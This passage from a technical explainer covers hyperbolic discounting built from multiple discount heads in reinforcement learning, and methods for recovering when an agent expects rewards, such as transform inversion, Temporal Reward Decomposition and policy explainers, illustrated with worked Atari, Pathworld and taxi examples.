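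Each Q_γ has an ordinary Bellman equation, so standard TD learning can estimate it. At k = 0.05, 88% of the weight falls on discount factors above 0.9, including 18% on those above 0.99.

### The finite sum

A network can have only so many heads, so Fedus and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over discounts γ₀ < γ₁ < γ₂ and so on:

Q_hyperbolic ≈ Σ (γᵢ₊₁ − γᵢ) w(γᵢ) Q_γᵢ.

The code uses an equivalent form in which the heads have discounts uᵢᵏ and the weights are uᵢ₊₁ − uᵢ. The points uᵢ = 1 − bⁱ are closer together near 1, and b is chosen to keep the largest discount at a level where training is stable.

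*Decoupling Time and Risk* uses this scheme with ten heads, k = 0.05 and an upper limit of 0.999. The heads' discounts are then 0, 0.945, 0.970 and so on up to 0.9985. These settings give the following weights:

| Steps until the reward | Exact hyperbola | Ten-head sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.005 |

The sum is too low because each head stands for an interval of discounts but uses the lowest one. The first head, with γ = 0, has about a third of the total weight and ignores everything after the current reward. At long delays, the sum falls exponentially at the rate of the largest discount. Using more heads or averaging the values at both ends of each interval would reduce the error.

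### Pathworld

To test the method, Fedus and colleagues built Pathworld, in which the agent makes one decision, which path to take. Path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i. The agent trains without danger, using hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.05. In the test, each episode draws a hidden hazard from the exponential prior with mean 0.05, and the agent may die at any step. They measure success by how closely the agent's estimates match the expected undiscounted reward under these hazards.

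The correct value of path i is i/(1 + 0.05i²). The table compares it with the value at γ = 0.975.

| Path | Length | Correct value | Value at γ = 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.67 | 1.81 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.22 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.22 | 2.66 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.67 | 0.80 |

With a discount of 0.975, the agent takes one of the two best paths, but it overvalues those paths and undervalues long ones. If the best paths were closed, the agent could choose badly among the rest. For example, it would take path 2 over path 10, though both are worth the same.

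The mean squared error, averaged over the paths, was 0.002 for the hyperbolic estimates, 0.566 for the best single discount factor, and between 1.461 and 2.809 for the others.

This test favours the hyperbola, because the agent's k matches the hazard exactly. Fedus and colleagues also tried agents with the wrong k:

| Agent's discounting | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 (correct) | 0.002 |
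| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | 0.493 |
| Best single exponential | 0.566 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.025 | 0.814 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 1.281 |

The paper concludes that a hyperbolic discount function is preferable to an exponential one even when the agent's prior is somewhat wrong. This is true when the exponential is poorly chosen, but the best exponential beats two of the three mismatched hyperbolas. Designers who can tune γ well but know little about the hyperbolic parameter k may therefore gain nothing from switching to a hyperbola.

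In a last test, the hazard was drawn from a uniform distribution with the same mean. The hyperbola's error was 0.235, only slightly lower than the exponential's 0.266 at γ = 0.975. The true chance of surviving 100 steps is 0.10. The hyperbola gives 0.17 and the exponential 0.08, so neither has the right shape.

According to Fedus and colleagues, hyperbolic discounting helps only when the hazard is uncertain and the agent must choose between small early rewards and large late ones. If the hazard is known, a single γ is optimal, and an agent that never faces such a tradeoff will make the same choices under any discount. Atari games mostly lack an uncertain hazard, which may be why acting on the hyperbolic values added little there.

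### Keeping track of elapsed time

Pathworld has only one decision, so the agent cannot change its plan later. In longer tasks, Fedus and colleagues' agent combines its heads with the same weights at every step, as if each step were the first. Its discount therefore depends only on the delay from the present, so by Strotz's result its plans can change over time.

An agent can avoid this by measuring every delay from the start of the episode. A reward at step 130 then has the weight 1/(1+130k) throughout, so the weights meet Lattimore and Hutter's condition. If d(t) is the weight at step t, the Bellman equation for the best policy becomes

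Q_t(s, a) = E[ r + (d(t+1)/d(t)) max Q_{t+1}(s′, a′) ].

The factor d(t+1)/d(t) replaces γ. At k = 1, it rises from 1/2 at the first step to 10/11 at the tenth. The best action can therefore depend on how much time has passed, even if the state is otherwise the same, so the agent needs the elapsed time as an input. Schultheis and colleagues derive the corresponding equation for continuous time and solve it with a network that takes time as an input. Their method works for any discount curve.

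Both *Decoupling Time and Risk* and Schultheis and colleagues object that Fedus and colleagues' static policy cannot model preference reversal. Here the term means making different choices in different problems, the pattern that Sozou's model explains. Suppose an agent with k = 0.2 per day can have 100 dollars now or 110 tomorrow. If it always measures delays from day 0, it takes the 100 on day 0 but waits for the 110 if the same offer comes on day 30. An agent that measures delays from the current day takes the 100 on both days. If both agents learn on day 0 that the offer will come on day 30, both plan to wait, but only the second changes its mind when the offer comes.

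*Decoupling Time and Risk* (February 2026) adapts the multi-head method to a fixed starting point. If wᵢ is a head's weight at the start, its weight after t steps is

wᵢγᵢᵗ / Σ wⱼγⱼᵗ.

Multiplying each head's weight by its discount factor at every step shifts weight towards the heads with high discount factors, just as surviving longer makes it more likely that the hazard rate is low. If two heads with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99 start with equal weights, the second has 99% of the total weight after 50 steps.

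The researchers trained agents on 50 Atari games for 40 million frames, with three runs per game. The table shows how often the agent with shifting weights outscored each alternative, and its median gain.

| Compared with | Games won | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed hyperbolic weights | 39 of 50 | 18.1% |
| Fixed hyperbolic weights, with elapsed time as input | 33 of 50 | 8.0% |
| The head with the largest discount alone | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |
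| A single discount of 0.99 | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |

The second row is the fairest comparison, because both agents receive the elapsed time. Its median gain is less than half that of the first row, so some of the first row's improvement probably comes from the extra input. The exponential agents in the last two rows do not receive the elapsed time, so those rows do not isolate the effect of the discount either.

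A longer horizon may explain part of the remaining gain. The head with the largest discount factor always has about 1% of the total weight when the weights are fixed, but its share reaches 46% after 1,000 steps, or a little over a minute of play, when they shift. The agent then looks much further ahead for most of a long game, which could raise its score whether or not consistency itself matters. The scores also use clipped rewards and exclude several very hard games, including Skiing and Montezuma's Revenge.

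Another test simulated an investor who starts with 100 and can buy one goal for 100 halfway through or another, worth twice as much, for 150 at the end. In 30-period runs, the investor bought the early goal 44% of the time with hyperbolic discounting (k = 0.05) and 28% of the time with exponential discounting (γ = 0.99). *Decoupling Time and Risk* presents this as a preference reversal that exponential discounting cannot capture. But the late goal's weight is 0.70 times the early goal's at k = 0.05, compared with 0.86 times at γ = 0.99. An exponential discount factor of about 0.976 would also give 0.70, so this choice between two dates does not require hyperbolic discounting.

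### Reading a hyperbolic value

A hyperbolic value contains more information about distant rewards than an exponential value that falls at a similar rate early on. At a delay of 500 steps, a reward of 100 still adds 3.8 to the value at k = 0.05, but practically nothing at γ = 0.975. The value is still a single number, though, and very different futures can produce the same one:

| What lies ahead | Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
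|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at once | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 in 20 steps | 50 | 12 | 82 |
| 300 in 100 steps | 50 | practically 0 | 110 |

The outputs of the exponential heads differ between these futures. An observer can compute the hyperbolic value from enough of these outputs but can't recover them from the hyperbolic value, so it is better to record the outputs before the agent combines them.

If only the combined output is available, the rise in value before a single reward may still show that the discount is not exponential. Under exponential discounting, the ratio of each value to the next stays at γ. For a hyperbolic critic with k = 0.05 that measures delay from the current step, the ratio is 0.992 at 100 steps from the reward, 0.967 at 10 and 0.952 at 1. A changing ratio is only a hint, because it can have other causes.

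If the agent measures delays from the start of the episode, the same future rewards have different values at different times. A reward of 100 that is 20 steps away is worth 50 at the start and 86 after 100 steps, because the Bellman equation divides each reward's discount weight by the weight at the current step. To interpret such a value, an observer needs to know both k and the elapsed time.

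## Recovering when reward is expected

The difference between two heads' values only roughly separates near rewards from distant ones. An observer can find out more precisely when an agent expects rewards by using values at several discounts to reconstruct the reward timeline, which lists the expected reward at each future step. Designers can also train a network to output the timeline directly.

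### Value as a function of the discount

Let r̂ₜ be the reward that the agent expects t steps from now under a fixed policy. The value of its current state at discount γ is then

V(γ) = r̂₀ + r̂₁γ + r̂₂γ² + r̂₃γ³ + …

V(γ) is a power series in γ whose coefficients are the reward timeline. Two different timelines cannot have the same value at every discount, so the whole curve determines every coefficient. V(0) is r̂₀, the slope at γ = 0 is r̂₁, and half the second derivative there is r̂₂.

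*A Local Temporal Difference Code for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Tano, Dayan and Pouget, 2020) points out that V(γ) is a z-transform, the discrete version of the Laplace transform. Writing γ as e^(−s) turns each weight γᵗ into e^(−st), the weight in a Laplace transform. Because the transform is invertible, an observer with exact values at every discount factor could compute the expected reward at every step. The values must be in reward units and belong to the same policy.

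The timeline of expected rewards can be used to compute values under any new discount, or with all rewards after a new deadline removed. In one simulation, Tano and colleagues shortened a task after 1,500 trials, which cut off a late reward. The timeline gave the new value immediately, while a method that had learned only the distribution of returns had to relearn it.

### Two heads and a single reward

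If only one reward lies ahead, two heads are enough. Suppose the reward is R and it is d steps away. The heads at 0.99 and 0.9 then output 0.99ᵈR and 0.9ᵈR. Dividing the first output by the second cancels R and leaves 1.1ᵈ, so

d = ln( V₀.₉₉ / V₀.₉ ) / ln 1.1.

If the outputs are 7.40 and 0.424, their ratio is 17.45, so d is 30 steps. Dividing 7.40 by 0.99³⁰ gives a reward of 10.

The table shows what happens when the 0.9 head is off by 0.1 and the 0.99 head is exact.

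| Actual reward | Output at γ = 0.9 | Estimated delay | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 30 steps | 0.424 (correct) | 30 steps | 10 |
| 10 in 30 steps | 0.524 | 27.8 steps | 9.8 |
| 10 in 30 steps | 0.324 | 32.8 steps | 10.3 |
| 10 in 60 steps | 0.018 (correct) | 60 steps | 10 |
| 10 in 60 steps | 0.118 | 40 steps | 8.2 |
| 10 in 60 steps | −0.082 | no solution | no solution |

An error of 0.1 in the 0.9 head's output shifts the estimated delay by less than three steps when the reward is 30 steps away. At 60 steps, the same error makes the estimate useless because the correct output is only 0.018. A head at 0.97 works better at this distance because its correct output is 1.61. Combined with the 0.99 head, it gives a delay between 57 and 63 steps for the same error.

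The formula also assumes only one possible arrival time. Suppose a reward of 10 will arrive in either 10 or 50 steps, with equal probability. The heads output 7.55 and 1.77. From these values, the formula infers a reward of 8.8 in about 15 steps, though no reward will arrive then. A third head can reveal the mistake. At γ = 0.97, a reward of 8.8 in 15 steps would be worth about 5.5, but the head outputs 4.8.

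The outputs of two heads are sometimes enough to rule out a single reward. If they have opposite signs, as they do for the agent that runs through a fire on its way to a prize, one reward can't have produced both.

### Why a few heads do not fix the timeline

Each head gives one equation, but each future step adds an unknown, so many reward timelines fit the same outputs. For example, with exact heads at discounts of 0.9 and 0.99, adding 8.91 to the current reward, subtracting 18.9 from the next one and adding 10 to the one after that would change neither output, because 8.91 − 18.9γ + 10γ² is zero at both discounts. With ten heads, a similar change to eleven consecutive rewards leaves every output unchanged.

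Knowing that rewards are never negative rules out some of these alternatives. But even with a head at every discount, small errors would leave many timelines that fit about equally well. For example, at γ = 0.96, a reward of 10 in 50 steps is worth 1.30, while two rewards of 5, one in 40 steps and one in 60, are worth 1.41. The two values differ most at this discount, so an observer cannot tell these futures apart if the heads have errors of 0.1.

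Low discount factors don't help recover the timing of distant rewards, because they give those rewards almost no weight. High discount factors give them enough weight, but neighbouring delays then have almost the same weight, so those delays are hard to tell apart.

### Inversion and noise

Tano and colleagues treat the inversion as a matrix problem. The heads' outputs equal a matrix times the timeline, where the matrix entry for head i and step t is γᵢᵗ. Singular value decomposition breaks the timeline into patterns of rewards, each with a singular value σ that measures how strongly the pattern affects the outputs.

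To recover a pattern from the outputs, the observer has to divide by σ. If σ is 0.001, an error of 0.01 in the outputs becomes an error of 10 in the timeline. Tano and colleagues therefore multiply each recovered pattern by

σ² / (α² + σ²),

where α is a constant that sets the amount of regularization. With α = 0.01, the error of 10 shrinks to about 0.1. However, a real pattern with the same σ also shrinks to 1% of its size.

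The patterns with small singular values mostly involve late rewards, so regularization weakens the recovered late rewards more than the early ones. Tano and colleagues show this with rewards of 1 at steps 1 and 8. Without noise or regularization, they recovered both rewards exactly. With regularization, even at α = 0.0001, the recovered rewards became smaller and more spread out as the delay grew. An observer who took this result at face value would conclude that the agent expects less from the later reward, or is less sure when it will come.

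Additional heads can correct the loss of information about reward size. For each discount, several heads learn to predict how often the reward will exceed different thresholds. Inverting these outputs gives the probability of each reward size at each step. Those probabilities must add up to 1, so the observer can rescale them. The correction does not restore the lost precision about timing, and it is impossible with ordinary heads, which predict only average rewards.

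Tano and colleagues got better results when they spaced the discounts evenly in 1/ln γ. For γ near 1, this amounts to spacing the effective horizons evenly.

Even an exact timeline of expected rewards does not show how rewards at different steps depend on each other. An expected reward of 5 in 10 steps and 5 in 50 steps could mean two certain rewards of 5, a single reward of 10 that is equally likely to arrive at either time, or an even chance of getting 10 at both times or nothing at all. The methods below that predict a timeline directly have the same limitation.

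### A timeline with coarser steps further ahead

A timeline can use wider spacing for the distant future, since precision falls with distance anyway. *Estimating scale-invariant future in continuous time* (Tiganj, Gershman and colleagues, 2018) describes a timeline whose points are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. With points at delays of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, eleven points reach 1,024 steps. The blur grows in proportion to the delay, so a forecast uncertain by 2 steps at a delay of 10 is uncertain by 20 at a delay of 100.

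Their model does not invert a set of critics. It starts with a memory of the past:

- A first layer contains units that respond to a stimulus and then decay exponentially, each at its own rate. Together they hold a Laplace transform of the recent past.
- A second layer approximately inverts the transform. Each of its units is most active at a particular time after the stimulus, and units for longer delays stay active for longer.
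- When a reward or another event occurs, the model strengthens the links between that event and the units active at that moment.

The next time the stimulus appears, the model uses these links to predict what usually follows and when. It computes the predictions for all delays in one parallel operation, so it does not have to simulate the future step by step.

Tiganj and colleagues use the example of very hot coffee, which burns the mouth now but tastes good in a few minutes. In a simulated version, one option brings a loss after 10 units of time and a larger gain after 20, and the other brings nothing. An agent that has to leave after 15 units should choose the second option, while an agent that can stay long enough to receive the gain should choose the first. Both decisions can be made from one timeline of expected rewards, but not from a single value for each option.

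Adding up the forecasts at the logarithmically spaced points gives a value that weights a reward at delay t in proportion to 1/t. This weighting resembles hyperbolic discounting at long delays. It has no built-in timescale, so if every delay in a task becomes four times as long, the relative values of the options stay the same.

The model has been less thoroughly developed for agents that act. Tiganj and colleagues study sequences of events that the agent only observes, and leave combining the model with a changing policy to later work. They also warn that the model may learn much more slowly than TD learning because it has to be exposed to all the possible sequences. Its inversion formula doesn't solve the noise problem for critics either. Tano and colleagues tried a formula of the same kind and found it very sensitive to errors because it depends on high-order derivatives.

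### Dopamine neurons with different discounts

Animals may learn values at several discounts too. Dopamine neurons become more active when outcomes are better than expected and less active when they are worse, so their activity resembles a TD error. The traditional model uses one discount for all of these neurons.

Two studies published together in *Nature* in 2025 found a range of discounts instead. *Understanding Dopamine Neurons on Multiple Timescales*, a report by Harvard's department of molecular and cellular biology, describes the first. Paul Masset, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in mice during two tasks. Each neuron discounted exponentially at a fixed rate, but the rates differed between neurons. Masset says researchers had previously regarded this variation as noise. Uchida says the results support the idea that hyperbolic discounting could come from a sum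 of exponentials.

In the second study, Margarida Sousa, Joe Paton, Daniel McNamee and colleagues in Lisbon gave mice odour cues that predicted rewards of different sizes or after different delays (Champalimaud Foundation, *Many Possible Futures*, 2025). Some neurons responded more to cues for immediate rewards and others more to cues for delayed ones. The neurons also differed in how strongly they responded to unexpectedly large rewards. The researchers used the responses of dozens of neurons to decode a map of when a reward might arrive and how large it might be. The map predicted how the mice behaved while they waited.

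When rewards usually came late, the neurons became more sensitive to delayed rewards, although their relative roles stayed the same. Decoding a reward timeline from such neurons would therefore require estimating their discount factors again in each setting.

*Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that dopamine signals in rats discount future rewards at different rates in different parts of the striatum, a region deep in the brain. Discounting was slowest in the ventral part and fastest in the dorsolateral part.

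These findings show that brains contain the kind of signals an inversion would need. They are weaker evidence that brains perform the inversion, because in the Lisbon study the researchers did the decoding. Masset says the next question is how the brain uses its many timescales in real decisions.

### Predicting each reward separately

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) avoids the inversion by changing the critic's output to a vector for each action, a method called Temporal Reward Decomposition. The first N entries are the next N expected rewards, each multiplied by its discount weight. The last entry, the tail, is the discounted sum of all later expected rewards. The N + 1 entries add up to the ordinary Q value.

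Their example is a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With γ = 0.95, the Q value is 3.26 for going up and 3.52 for going down. The vectors show where the difference comes from:

| Step | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 3.26 | 0.81 |
| Total | 3.26 | 3.52 |

Dividing each entry by its discount weight recovers the chest's 4 points and the 1 point from each of the four coins. Both routes total 4 points before discounting, and the drone prefers the coins because most of them come sooner than the chest.

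The training target follows from the Bellman equation. A reward the agent expects two steps from now will be one step away after its next move. The algorithm therefore multiplies the next state's vector by γ and shifts every entry one place later. The reward just received fills the first place, and the last two entries merge into the new tail.

Suppose the drone's critic has N = 3 and the drone has just started down, with no reward for the first move. The next state has four coins ahead, so its vector is 1, 0.95 and 0.90, with a tail of 0.86. The target for the first state is then:

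| Entry | Calculation | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Reward now | reward received | 0 |
| Reward in 1 step | 0.95 × 1 | 0.95 |
| Reward in 2 steps | 0.95 × 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Tail | 0.95 × (0.90 + 0.86) | 1.67 |

The loss is the squared difference between target and prediction, averaged over the entries. Each entry must be trained on its own target. When Towers and colleagues trained the network only on the sum of the entries, it did not learn the correct timeline, because many different vectors have the same sum.

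The vector used for the next state is always that of the action with the highest total, so all entries describe one policy. Separate Q-learning heads do not guarantee this. Noise is also less of a problem than with inversion, because an observer only has to divide each entry by its discount weight. At γ = 0.99, this division enlarges an error in the fortieth entry by about 50%.

For longer horizons, each entry can cover several steps. Six five-step entries cover the same span as 30 one-step entries, but they don't distinguish between rewards at different steps within an entry. The first entry's target is then the discounted sum of the next five rewards in the agent's recorded play. Some of those rewards can result from exploratory moves or, in stored experience, from actions chosen by older versions of the policy.

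### Retrained Atari agents

Towers and colleagues tested the method by retraining existing DQN agents. The new network, or student, first learned for a million steps from the stored experience of the original agent, or teacher. It then played for another four million steps. An extra term in the loss pulled the student's choices towards the teacher's. One run took about seven hours on a single graphics processor.

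The researchers varied the number of entries and the number of steps per entry on three games, with three runs per setting. All settings ended close to the teacher's score, and adding entries did not reduce performance, which surprised them. The table gives the scores from one run with 25 entries.

| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
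| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

Training ran about 10% slower than for an ordinary DQN agent, at 248 steps per second instead of 274. Part of the slowdown came from running the teacher alongside the student, so the larger output alone slowed training by less than 10%.

The agents used for the explanations had 40 entries, each covering one step. DQN clips rewards, and in these games a clipped reward is either 0 or 1. Dividing each entry by its discount weight therefore gives the predicted probability of scoring at that step.

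The agent predicted rewards at regular intervals, about every 8 or 9 steps in Space Invaders and about every 15 in Breakout. At the usual 15 decisions a second, that is a little over half a second and one second. This spacing makes sense because the player can shoot aliens or break bricks only at intervals.

On one Space Invaders screen, the predictions had sharp peaks 6 and 15 steps ahead. The third expected reward was spread over steps 23 and 24, and the fourth over steps 30 to 40. Low probabilities at these later steps may reflect uncertainty about when a reward will come, not whether it will. If a reward is certain to come but equally likely at any of ten steps, each step gets a probability of 0.1, and the sum over the ten steps, 1, is the expected number of rewards.

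### What affects near and distant rewards

Because each reward has its own output, an observer can examine which parts of the screen influence that output. Towers and colleagues used GradCAM, a method that measures how strongly an output responds to features in different parts of an image. On a Breakout screen, the prediction for the next step depended mostly on the ball, while the prediction for 40 steps ahead depended more on the bricks.

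This fits the game, since the ball's position determines whether it is about to hit a brick, while the remaining bricks matter for longer. With an ordinary critic, GradCAM would give only one map for the total value. The maps show what the network's output is sensitive to, but looking plausible doesn't prove that they explain its predictions. A direct test is to remove some bricks from the screen and see whether the distant predictions change more than the near ones.

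The vectors can also explain why an agent prefers one action to another. In Seaquest, a submarine game, Towers and colleagues subtracted the vector for firing from the vector for doing nothing. The difference had one positive and one negative spike, and was close to zero afterwards. Firing now brought a reward slightly earlier than waiting did, but the choice otherwise made no lasting difference.

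The Q values alone would hardly reveal when reward is expected. Suppose firing brings a reward of 1 in 5 steps and waiting brings the same reward in 8. At γ = 0.99, the two actions differ in value by only 0.03. An observer could not tell whether this gap came from a three-step delay or from a 3% lower chance of scoring.

### The tail and the original agent

The Atari agents used γ = 0.99, so 67% of the discount weight lies beyond the 40 steps that the vector covers. An agent that expects 0.5 points per step forever has a total value of 50, of which the 40 separate entries account for only 16.6 and the tail for the other 33.4. The tail is a single number, as ambiguous as an ordinary value, so the vector leaves most of the reward such an agent expects unexplained.

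At 15 decisions a second, 40 steps last 2.7 seconds, which is long enough to show the next few hits in Breakout but not a plan that takes a minute. To leave only 10% of the weight in the tail, the network would need about 230 one-step entries, or 40 entries of six steps each, which would cover 240 steps. Towers and colleagues say further work is needed to test whether their results hold for larger vectors and more complex environments.

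The explanations also describe the retrained agent, which may not behave like the original. Its total values came close to the original's, and its training encouraged similar choices, but agents with similar scores can still choose differently in the states that interest an observer. In Ms. Pac-Man, the retrained agent scored 13% more in the reported run, so the two may well have played differently. Before using the timeline to explain the original agent, the observer should at least check that both agents choose the same action in the state in question and in the states that follow.

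An observer can test the individual predictions by recording many games and comparing each predicted probability with how often the agent scored at that delay. Scores and total values are not enough to show whether the predictions are right, because errors in two predictions can cancel in the sum.

### Explaining a policy without retraining it

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and trains a separate predictor, called an explainer. The explainer can be trained on data from a different policy that explores more, so it can also predict what would happen after actions the agent would not normally take.

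The explainer learns the value of the next h rewards for every h up to a chosen limit. It uses fixed-horizon TD learning, which Kristopher De Asis and colleagues introduced in 2020. The target for h rewards is

r + γQₕ₋₁(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the policy under study would choose next. Since Qₕ₊₁ contains exactly one more reward than Qₕ, subtraction gives the expected reward h steps ahead:

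r̂ₕ = (Qₕ₊₁ − Qₕ) / γʰ.

This calculation can also amplify errors. If each value may be off by 0.01, the estimate for 30 steps ahead may be off by 0.47 at γ = 0.9. The explainer has a finite horizon, so it can use γ = 1 instead of the agent's discount. The same estimate is then off by at most 0.02.

Ruggeri and colleagues argue that an explainer cannot learn the separate rewards directly from another policy's data. This is true if the explainer trains on recorded sequences, because those contain the other policy's later actions. When each entry covers one step, the shifted target of Towers and colleagues avoids the problem by using the preferred next action instead of the recorded one, so the subtraction is not strictly necessary.

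Explainers can predict events as well as rewards. Ruggeri and colleagues tested this on a simulated taxi that has to pick up a passenger and drop them off before it runs out of fuel. The reward is +10 for the pickup, +20 for the drop-off, −1 for each move, and −100 if the tank is empty. Each move uses one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of failing because of traffic. The explainers predicted the probability of six events at each future step, including pickup, refuelling and failure.

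Two starting states that differed by a single unit of fuel led to different plans:

| Event | 10 units of fuel | 9 units of fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Refuelling | only if traffic delays the taxi early on | steps 4 to 12 |
| Pickup | steps 4 to 5 | steps 18 to 23 |
| Drop-off | steps 9 to 10 | steps 23 to 29 |

In another state, the policy preferred a short route on which the taxi had about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. A designer who finds this risk too high could increase the penalty for an empty tank. The event probabilities show the risk separately, whereas a value estimate would combine it with the fares and the cost of driving.

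The taxi task is small enough to compute the correct probabilities exactly. The mean squared errors were all below 0.001, and Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable. But the largest single errors ranged from 0.12 to 0.28 for the actions the policy chose, depending on the event, and from about 0.2 to 0.78 for other actions. A low average error is easier to achieve when most events have a probability near zero at most steps. The large errors for other actions matter most when an observer asks why the agent did not choose one of them.

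The errors were mostly underestimates. All values started at zero, and a low estimate at one horizon lowers the training targets for longer horizons. A low predicted chance of failure in the distant future may therefore mean only that the explainer needs more training.

An explainer forecasts what the policy will bring about, which can differ from what the agent's critic predicts. If the critic greatly overestimates the value of a route, the explainer still shows the modest rewards that the route brings, so comparing the two can reveal the critic's mistake. Suppose rewards never exceed 1 and a critic outputs 60 for a state at γ = 0.99, while the explainer's first 200 expected rewards have a discounted sum of 20. Later rewards can add at most 13.4, so either the critic's estimate is far too high or the explainer's forecast is too low. Running the policy from that state many times would show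 which.
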